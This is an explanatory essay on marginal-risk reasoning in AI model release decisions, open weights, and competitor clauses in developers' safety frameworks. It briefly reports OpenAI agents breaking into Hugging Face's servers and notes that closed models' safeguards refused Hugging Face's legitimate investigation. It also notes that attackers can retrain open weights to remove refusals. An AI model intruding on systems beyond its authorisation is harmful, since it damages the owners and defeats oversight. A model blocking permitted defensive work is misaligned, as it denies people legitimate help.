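# Marginal Risk and Collective Action in Releasing AI Models

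## What developers compare when they release a model

A developer that has finished training an AI model must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what protection against misuse. Developers often base part of this decision on whether similar models are already available, reasoning that if they are, one more adds little risk. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds compared with a stated reference point, and total risk is the risk from all available AI models together. Even if each release adds little, many releases can raise total risk to a level that nobody would have accepted at the outset. But a developer may achieve nothing by withholding its model if a rival's model enables the same harm. Researchers and companies disagree about what a developer in that position should do.

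### Releases, safeguards and safety frameworks

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, 2026). Developers usually keep the weights on servers they control and let customers use the model through a chat application or a programming interface (API). This lets them watch for abuse, block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model.

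A more cautious developer gives access only to selected customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic offered the model to trusted defenders, who could look for flaws in critical software before attackers had anything comparable (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

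Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are at the other end. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a determined attacker could retrain the two open-weight models to stop them refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could not add protection or revoke access afterwards.

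Developers also combine these channels by releasing a model in stages. The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, gave it to a small group of partners, and later published the weights. It planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* (2026).

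Safeguards reduce the harm a model can do. They include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, screening what users ask, monitoring what the model does, limiting who gets access, and protecting the weights against theft. They cost money, take time, and sometimes block legitimate work. When OpenAI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation because it looked like an attack, CBS News reports, so the company used open-weight models instead. A developer therefore benefits from dropping a safeguard, and its customers may too.

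Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that thirteen organisations had one by October 2025. The frameworks cover a narrow set of extreme dangers, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and AI systems that act against human intentions.

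*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the frameworks used by members of the Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A developer first tests whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario where that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For that judgement in particular, the developer has to decide what to compare the risk with.

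### The choice of baseline

To measure marginal risk, a developer compares its new model with a baseline state of the world. Williams and colleagues consider this sensible in general, for a practical reason. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data for calculating the absolute probability that a given model will cause one. But a developer can still find out whether the new model helps a would-be attacker more than some alternative does.

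*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives similar advice for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but adds that a developer should state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate marginal risk. Analysts break a scenario such as a cyberattack into parameters and estimate each one for an attacker who has no language model, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. They then estimate how much risk language models add. The method is poorly suited to the risk of people losing control of an AI system, because there is no earlier version of that risk to measure.

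Williams and colleagues list four baselines for a comparison of this kind:

- Human performance. Evaluators set the model's results on a task beside those of people. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argue that such comparisons need more rigour before they mean much.
- An earlier date. Anthropic, as the Frontier Model Forum described its policy in mid-2025, used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model before safeguards.
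- The developer's own last model. The UK's AI Security Institute took this approach in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- A rival's model. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains the release of its open-weight model Inkling mainly in these terms. The company asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed, and concluded that it probably would not. It did not treat equal capability as enough, and also considered whether Inkling's ease of use or customisation would make harmful abilities easier to reach.

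A developer can also compare one form of release with another. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions the added risk of publishing a model's weights instead of offering the same model through an API.

Developers do not agree on which of these to use (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026), so two companies that both report a small marginal risk may be making quite different claims.

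For questions about total risk, the most important distinction is between a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) defines the first as a world without modern AI models, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and the second as a world that includes the riskiest models already available. Only the post-AI baseline changes over time, because each release becomes part of the world with which the next developer compares its own model.

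### One model, different verdicts

The choice of baseline can greatly change how much risk GLM-5.3 appears to add. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview, in 2026, was the first model to build a full exploit unaided, then no model could do so in 2023. Against that pre-AI baseline, GLM-5.3 adds a great deal of risk.

Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on a benchmark for writing exploits against the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. By that comparison, GLM-5.3 adds almost no new capability if the baseline includes Mythos Preview.

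But Mythos Preview was open only to selected users, and the comparison changes again if the baseline includes only models that anyone can obtain. On a second Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, did so in none. That rate is low, but the ability is new in a model that anyone can download.

These figures need care because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and because a benchmark measures ability, which is only one factor in harm. The gap also depends on which model GLM-5.3 is compared with. Z.ai's own figures put it well behind the later Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, though nobody had independently verified them when The Standard reported them. Still, all three comparisons concern the same model, and a developer could cite any of them in good faith. For deliberate misuse, the last is more informative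 than the one with Mythos Preview, since an attacker who cannot get a restricted model gains little from it.

A developer can also use both a fixed standard and a comparison, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. It asked whether an attacker could train the model further to reach the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which was the fixed standard. For the comparison, it asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

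In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, using hacking challenges and biological tasks with web browsing. The resulting model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" capability level. Compared with other open models, it might raise biological capabilities slightly, without substantially advancing the frontier.

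Both tests supported release. They would have given conflicting results for a model that crossed the threshold but only matched what was already available. The dispute about marginal risk is mostly about such models.

### Five developers and one harm

An example with invented numbers shows why the conflict is hard to settle. Five developers each have a similar model, and each gains 10 by releasing it without safeguards. Society loses 100 when the first model is released and nothing more when others follow.

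| Developers that release | Total benefit | Total harm | Net result | Change made by the latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | −90 | −90 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | −80 | +10 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −70 | +10 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | −60 | +10 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | −50 | +10 |

Suppose four developers have released their models. The fifth compares the world with its model to the world without it and finds that releasing adds 10 of benefit and no harm. This is correct, and holding back would only make the net result worse. But any of the five could reason the same way about the other four. If they all do so and release, the result is 50 of benefit minus 100 of harm, a loss of 50, when they could have had zero by all holding back. This is a collective-action problem, in which choices that are reasonable for each member leave the group worse off than another set of choices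 would.

If each developer's baseline includes the other four releases, each developer's contribution to the harm is zero. These contributions add up to zero, although the total harm is 100. A pre-AI baseline avoids this error. Each developer would then weigh a harm of 100 against a gain of 10 and hold back, and if all five did so, there would be neither harm nor gain. But if only one developer uses this baseline, it gives up 10 and prevents nothing, because the other four have already caused the harm.

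The table also shows that the first release fails even the marginal test, since it changes the outcome from zero to minus 90. Someone has to make that mistake, or not care, before the others can use it to justify their own releases. A developer might count only its own gain of 10, or misjudge how dangerous its model is. All five could also release without anyone going first, if each includes in its baseline the models it expects its rivals to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns about this case, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If the first model is open-weight, its release can't be undone, so the outcome can't return to zero.

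The example assumes that the harm is fully substitutable, meaning that one available model is enough to enable all of it and similar models add nothing. Additive harm grows with each further model or user. Williams and colleagues expect accidents such as bad health advice to be additive, so the fifth developer could not count its added harm from them as zero. How far the example applies to a real release depends on which kind of harm the release involves, which has to be determined from evidence.

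There are three positions on how a developer should judge a release. The first is that it should consider how much risk the model adds to what already exists, an approach that draws on the marginal-risk analysis of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. The second is that a developer should hold back only if its rivals do. At least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined refer, explicitly or implicitly, to rivals' models as a point of comparison. The third, found in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that developers need absolute limits that don't depend on what others release, especially for open weights. This is because the total risk from all models could grow with every round of releases if developers use existing models as the baseline.

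## The case for judging a release by what it adds

On this view, a developer should be held responsible only for harm that people could not have done without its release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out a method for identifying that harm. The method covers deliberate misuse of open-weight models and compares their risk with that of closed models, older technology such as web search, or another relevant reference point.

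The method was a response to a confused debate. Some researchers had shown that an open language model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, while others pointed out that this information was already on the internet. Both groups were right, but they could still reach opposite conclusions about the model because they had not agreed on what to compare it with.

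### Six steps, applied to software flaws

The method borrows from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied it to automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find flaws an attacker could exploit. Their analysis dates from February 2024.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here the attackers range from individual hackers to groups with state backing.
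2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They also need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run similar tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
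4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model. A closed model was not clearly safer, because its developer would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a security engineer's.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Language models can help defenders too, for example by extending how much code a fuzzer covers.
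6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded in 2024 that the marginal risk was low. Developments since then have cast doubt on the assumptions in the sixth step. In some tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 can write working exploits as well as find flaws. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was in effect an attempt to preserve the defenders' head start. The 2024 conclusion can't settle whether defenders still have that head start, but readers can see which assumptions to check again.

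The method can also count against a release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but users can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person and then share the adapted model with people who have no particular skill. There were already several documented cases of harm. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be considerable, but thought it was generally too late to stop the underlying models from spreading, because many of them run on a phone or laptop. They recommended acting against the adapted models and the distribution of the images.

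They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, against the six steps. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six steps. The other six studies did not establish that open models increased the risk, though the researchers noted that this didn't make those studies wrong. It also doesn't show that the marginal risk was small, because the comparison needed to settle the question is missing.

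### Why measure a difference

One argument for the marginal approach is that nobody can measure total risk well. In aviation, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites this rule as an example of a concrete limit, but also reports that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, which makes any estimate hard to check against events.

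Estimating how much a release increases risk takes less information than estimating the total risk. Suppose attackers make N attempts a year, each succeeds with probability p, and each success causes harm H. The expected annual harm is N × p × H. If a new model raises the probability of success to q, the expected harm becomes N × q × H, which is q/p times as large. Researchers can estimate q/p in an experiment without knowing N or H.

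A developer can't decide from the ratio alone whether the increase is acceptable, because the added harm is N × (q − p) × H, and estimating it requires some idea of N and H. The ratio also leaves out people who would never have tried without the model, since they increase N. The argument supports measuring differences in general but doesn't show which baseline to use.

### What withholding a model costs

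Supporters also argue that withholding a model gives up real benefits and prevents no harm if the same capability is already available. Much of the benefit comes from being able to inspect and change the weights. Some research on how models work internally is impossible through an API. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need access to the same model, which a company may have retired. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending sensitive data to the developer.

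Open weights also save others the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million, at February 2024 prices. A smaller company can instead adapt the finished weights, for example to a language that large developers neglect. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, counts over 140,000 shared derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. It warns of "digital feudalism", in which users and businesses without capable open models would have to rent essential technology from a few large firms.

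Tse and colleagues point out that open models also benefit defenders, who can adapt them and run them on their own infrastructure when responding to an attack. Hugging Face's use of open models in July 2026 is an example.

These benefits have limits. Some kinds of research need the training data as well as the weights, and publishing weights does little to reduce concentration in the chip and cloud industries. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented. The number of derivative models shows that people experiment with open models, but it doesn't measure how much they gain.

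To be consistent, a developer that counts only the risk its model adds to existing ones should also count only the benefit it adds. A hospital that can already run a good open model on its own computers, for example, gains little privacy from another. The benefits of openness as a whole are a good argument against banning open models, but a weaker argument for any particular release. A developer that relies on the marginal test should be able to say what its model does that the available ones do not, such as running on cheaper hardware or handling a new language.

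### The comparison with other policy

Marginal reasoning is common in public policy, where a measure is usually evaluated by comparing the world with it to the world without it. The AI Frontiers commentary adds that regulators normally permit general-purpose technology and restrict it only on good evidence. It argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, since nobody would accept limits on groceries, electricity or the web because of unproven risks. Restrictions would apply only where a model poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Those measures may lie outside the AI industry, since banks can block suspicious payments and suppliers can control the materials needed for weapons.

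The analogy is imperfect because a regulator can close a shop or disconnect a power line, while nobody can recall published weights. The commentary accepts that withdrawal may be impossible. It also relies on the claim that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". That claim dates from August 2025, eight months before Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and is now outdated, at least for cyberattacks.

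The commentary also objects to what it sees as a growing consensus among companies that open models should stay behind the best closed models. This objection goes further than the marginal test would allow, because the test is most demanding for the first open model to reach a dangerous capability, when nothing comparable is available to download. Anyone who wants open models to lead also needs to argue either that the benefits outweigh the added risk or that the risk is small in absolute terms.

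### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on the absolute size of one such risk comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do work similar to building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, 76 had the internet without AI tools, and 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

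The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Some other results favoured the group with AI. In that group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After the trial, they added a statistical model that pooled the tasks, and used it to estimate that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

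The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The same models did very well on written biology tests, so a developer that compared only test scores could easily overestimate how much its model helps a novice in the lab.

But the trial can't show that language models add nothing. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The participants were also novices with four hours of AI training, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image. More skilled users might have got more from the same tools. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and the newest models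 in the trial date from August 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers of the models tested, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. The team registered its main outcome in advance and assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from, which reduces the risk of bias.

The trial's control group matters as much to the marginal-risk debate as its result. That group had no AI, so the baseline was pre-AI. The other group could switch between three companies' models, so the trial measured the models' combined effect. If that effect on novices was small in mid-2025, the effect of any one model was probably small too, whichever baseline a developer prefers. The trial therefore supports releasing models of that generation, as far as this one danger is concerned, but it does not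 show that a developer may ignore a large combined effect because its own share is small.

### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

A developer about to release a model usually can't wait for an eight-week trial, so it compares test scores instead. OpenAI did this before it released the gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because this release could not be undone.

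OpenAI researchers compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could produce with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology results were mixed.

| Biology test | Worst-case gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
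| Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better than the open models |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About 3 to 5 points better on average than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, and this contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* gives a similar reason. On most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model without special training came close to the worst-case version.

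The team deliberately made the comparison harder on gpt-oss by modifying only that model, and not its rivals, to be more dangerous. An attacker could modify the rivals too, which would narrow the gap. But even without the extra training, gpt-oss beat the other open models at troubleshooting, so the training doesn't explain all of the difference on that task.

Other weaknesses could hide risk. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some results had margins of error several points wide. The comparison also covered only scores, though a model that is easier to run or adapt may be more useful to an attacker than its score indicates. OpenAI advertised the gpt-oss models as efficient on consumer hardware, which benefits most users but could also help attackers in ways the scores don't measure.

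*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses OpenAI's results to report that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. On these figures, gpt-oss added little because other open models had also nearly caught up with the closed one. OpenAI used its fixed "High" threshold to decide the separate question of whether the level they had all reached was safe. Wallace and colleagues recommend keeping both tests, since a series of open releases, each adding little, could otherwise reach a dangerous level.

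### How guidance from 2026 uses the comparison

Newer guidance uses marginal risk to decide how closely to examine a release. The framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint product of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, sorts open-weight models by how they compare with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance, while a model well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance by the industry and its community.

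This is a sensible way to allocate limited testing capacity, but using closed models as the reference point favours release. A model can be well below the closed frontier and still be the most dangerous one available to download. As the frontier advances, a given level of ability also moves into a lighter category, even if society is no better at coping with it. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in how these categories are defined.

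The framework has two safeguards against this. It sets red lines for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks and suspends the release of any model that crosses one, whatever its rank. Developers should also check periodically whether the combined effect of many releases calls for a different threshold.

### What the view has to concede

Kapoor and colleagues do not present their method as a complete rule for release decisions. It has no way to weigh added benefits against added risk, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI systems take control from people. A developer that relies on marginal risk for those dangers is using it for something they didn't design it for.

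Even for deliberate misuse, the claim that a model "adds little risk" is meaningful only if the developer names the baseline and the date. Others can check OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss because OpenAI lists the models and tests behind it. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. They also recommend retesting a model after any material change, including a change in how the developer releases it, because earlier results may no longer apply.

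The measurement also has to be honest, which is harder to ensure when the company running the tests profits from the release. AI Frontiers strongly favours openness but would accept a requirement that frontier developers get an outside evaluation, share the results with government institutes and document their reasons for releasing.

An honest report would also include the largest difference that the tests could have missed. Hong and colleagues did this when they gave 2.62 as the plausible upper limit for their pooled estimate. The difference between two similar models is usually smaller than the difference between having a model and having none, so a developer comparing its model with a rival's needs even more precise tests than Hong and colleagues did. If it has only a few noisy scores, it may find no added risk only because its tests were too weak to detect any.

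## The case for holding back only if rivals do

A developer can also use a competitor clause in its safety framework to set out in advance how its safeguards will depend on what its rivals do. Some clauses let a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival has an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Others oblige it to hold back if its rivals are careful too. OpenAI's clause is of the first kind, as was Anthropic's until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with a promise to do more in certain cases, such as when its rivals are careful.

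The reasoning behind both kinds is that one company's strict safeguards achieve little if others offer the same capability without them. Safeguards also take money and time, so a strict developer may fall behind. On this view, a developer should accept these drawbacks only when its restraint can make the world safer, which depends on what its rivals do.

### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, originally committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The first version, from September 2023, allowed one narrow exception that depended on other developers. Williams and colleagues quote it as applying in an "extreme emergency" and give the example of a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Anthropic might then loosen its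 restrictions, but only in consultation with government authorities.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause, which it kept in its May 2025 revision. The new clause did not require an emergency. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that the added risk would be "small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press for regulation in the United States to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

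Under the 2023 version, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions to help prevent a catastrophe. From 2024, it could loosen them simply because they no longer added much safety. The later version relies on the marginal argument, although Anthropic's fixed thresholds still applied until a rival passed one.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI had no competitor clause in its first framework, from 2023. It added a section on marginal risk to the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to Williams and colleagues, the section applies if another developer's model has "High" or "Critical" capability, the two levels at which OpenAI requires safeguards, and lacks comparable protection. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for its own models, on these conditions:

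1. OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition lets OpenAI decide what counts as a meaningful increase. The duty to acknowledge the change is more useful to outsiders because it gives them a specific decision to question. The third condition prevents OpenAI from merely matching a careless rival, but it requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Several developers with the same clause could all weaken their safeguards until each was only slightly stricter than the worst of them. All three conditions assume that OpenAI can assess the rival's model and safeguards, which may be difficult.

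OpenAI did not need this clause to release gpt-oss in 2025, because even the worst-case version remained below the "High" threshold.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the new rules or whether they keep the marginal-risk section.

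### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Williams and colleagues found vaguer references to rivals in four other frameworks in October 2025, and the companies may have changed the wording since.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in the September 2025 version of its framework, announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). But it kept a narrower passage on protecting model weights from theft, under which the company may adjust the security level for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

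Meta's framework of February 2025 includes the comparison in the threshold itself. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this would exempt any model if a rival's model could already enable the same harm. Meta would then not need to weaken a safeguard or announce an exception, because its model would never have crossed the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

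They also note that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below its critical threshold. They say this may lead Meta to accept weaker safeguards, and that other companies that compare themselves with Meta could then weaken theirs.

Microsoft considers how much capability a model adds beyond other tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore affect how dangerous either company judges a new model to be, though in these passages neither says it would lower a safeguard because a rival had.

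### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do, and separately recommends what the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

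For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans differ little from the industry recommendation. If a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections, called ASL-3. It expects these to meet the industry recommendation as well.

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendation for the industry is wider for a model that could help a well-funded team design a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. But it recommends that developers across the industry have a strong argument that such a team would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if the team tried to steal the model. This would probably require security close to SL4, a demanding standard developed by the research institute RAND.

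Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) explains why the company gave up its earlier promise. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice the evidence was unclear. Anthropic's models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies had finished. Governments also did less than the company had hoped.

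The announcement adds that a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. RAND describes its SL5 standard, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Much of this explanation has little to do with careless rivals, whom the 2024 clause already covered. The clause did not let Anthropic continue if every rival was careful but the required safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic could still have kept its promise by stopping when it could no longer provide those safeguards. It rejected that option on the grounds that stopping alone might make the world less safe.

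### Appendix A: what Anthropic still promises

Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on what its rivals do. They are in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under the heading "Commitments Related to Competitors". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists three situations.

Two of them involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as only those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models meet the threshold if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

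Doubling here means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Being able to help design a new biological weapon would not by itself make a model count as highly capable.

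Appendix A first covers the case in which Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has or is about to have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get it. But the commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress can end the delay before Anthropic has solved the safety problem. The company also sets a higher standard for starting the delay (clear evidence) than for ending it (a change of belief).

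Another commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and will delay its own work if necessary. The commitment does not apply if even one such competitor is careless or secretive.

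The remaining commitment is not limited to highly capable models. If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. The company does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

Neither promise of delay applies when one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and version 3.4 says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Both statements leave the decision to Anthropic. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation in the appendix applies.

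### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Version 3.4 has separate rules for decisions that rely on marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small. It must then publish four things in its Risk Report, an assessment that it issues every three to six months:

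- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or building better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

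These rules go further than the 2024 clause, which required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk but not to publish a comparison with its competitors. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who normally approve the report, also makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. Unless someone else decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role, the officer could determine whether the report needs further approval. Outside experts must review the report only if it covers highly capable models and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk, although the trust can request a review at any time.

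The table compares the clauses. A dash means that the policy, or Williams and colleagues' account of it, mentions no disclosure specific to that clause.

| Policy | Trigger | What the developer may or must do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen restrictions after consulting government | — |
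| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower safeguards, and would call for US regulation | The overall level of risk from AI systems, including Anthropic's own |
| Anthropic, 2026: in the lead | Highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Must delay as needed until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead | — |
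| Anthropic, 2026: careful competitors | Strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can contain catastrophic risk | Must match their risk reduction, and delay if necessary | — |
| Anthropic, 2026: better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence of a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | — |
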